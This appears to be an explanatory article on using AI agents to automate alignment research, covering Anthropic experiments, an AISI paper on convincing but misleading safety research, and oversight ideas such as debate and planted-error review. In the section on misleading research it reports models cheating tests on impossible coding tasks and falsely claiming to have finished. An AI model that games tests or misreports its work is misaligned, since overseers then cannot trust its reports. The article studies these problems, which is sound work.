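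Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure probably overstates the gain, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve a set of benchmark scores, while the normal procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. The team also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

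These results are impressive for problems whose solutions can be scored, but they are weaker evidence of original thinking. Of the proposed methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent used the same published technique. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment also converged on a few similar ideas unless people gave each agent a different starting point.

### How much the two kinds of research overlap

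Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model becomes less honest when it thinks nobody will check its work. The table breaks the project into four steps.

| Step | What it involves | Shared with ordinary AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Deciding what counts as dishonesty and which situations would reveal it | Partly |
| Writing code | Building the test situations and the training program | Almost entirely |
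| Running experiments | Training models, fixing crashes, comparing results | Almost entirely |
| Judging the evidence | Deciding whether honesty in the test predicts honesty after release | Partly |

Companies are already training models heavily on the two middle steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later.

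Forethought wants to restrict automated AI research, which might require developers to withhold these skills from a model. But a model without these skills could not test its own ideas about alignment.

Anthropic's existing restraint has little effect on AI research skill, as Opus 5 illustrates. The model was worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but its system card describes the two as comparable at AI research. This suggests that a model can be weaker at hacking and still be just as useful for building its successors. Anthropic had no policy of holding back AI research skill, so the result doesn't prove that doing so is impossible.

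Framing questions and judging evidence offer more room to separate alignment skills from general research skills. In ordinary AI research, a developer can often judge a change by whether benchmark scores rise, but an alignment researcher also has to ask whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Training on that judgement might help alignment research more than it helps other research, though good judgement is useful in both. The Next Web reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human's, and that Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. General progress seems to be improving this part of research too.

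If the same model can do both kinds of research, what it works on may matter more than its capability profile. A supporter of handing research over to AI argues similarly that computing power and access to the best models matter more than any special skill. A company with a good general research model could assign more copies to alignment. A non-profit with an excellent conceptual model but few chips could test little of what the model proposed. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research, but warns that the split is a poor measure of effort because safety work usually needs less computation than training a frontier model.

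More computing power helps less with conceptual work, where the difficulty is knowing whether an answer is right. Running more copies of a model with poor judgement could just produce more bad theories of alignment.

### Research that only looks convincing

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AISI, argues that AI could produce dangerously misleading safety research even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is consistently wrong.

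Many questions in alignment can't be tested directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from it about the powerful model.

If developers train research agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones reviewers miss. Some of these may be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Current models already oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

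Scientists in other fields make such mistakes and usually correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

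Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. It runs ten studies, and each result is three times as likely if the model is honest as if it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is honest become 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals is then at least 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, which is nearly 3,000 times higher than if the studies were independent. Using AI agents for the research makes this worse, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

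### Tasks with known answers, debate and human review

Developers could train and test agents on research that people finished after the agents' training data ends. For instance, they could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project and compare its next steps with what the researchers did and found. This resembles training a forecaster on past events, and it would reward good judgement as well as good code. But it works only where people have already established the answer. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests would learn nothing about the aspects of honesty that the tests don't measure.

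Debate is meant to make hard questions easier to judge. Two AI systems argue over whether a conclusion is sound, and each looks for the weakest step in the other's case, so a human has to judge only the disputed step. This could work well when an argument is a chain of deductions, because one broken step is enough to refute it. It is less suited to a safety assessment that combines many uncertain studies. The disputed step might be whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a large one, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

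Human review seems to work for now as a safeguard on research with a clear score. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect review to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable. They hope that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train models on research that is harder to score. Someone would first have to show that a method that works on tasks with known answers also works on tasks without them, where results are hard to check.

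Another difficulty is that agents can write papers faster than people can read them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that reviewers could examine closely. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original work from those studies alone. Its accuracy would show how much of the original work the studies had captured, but not whether the original conclusions were true.

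They also propose testing the reviewers. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another would look for them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it could count how many the reviewers missed. This would help developers judge how far to trust human review of AI-written research, at least for the kinds of error the first team thought to plant.
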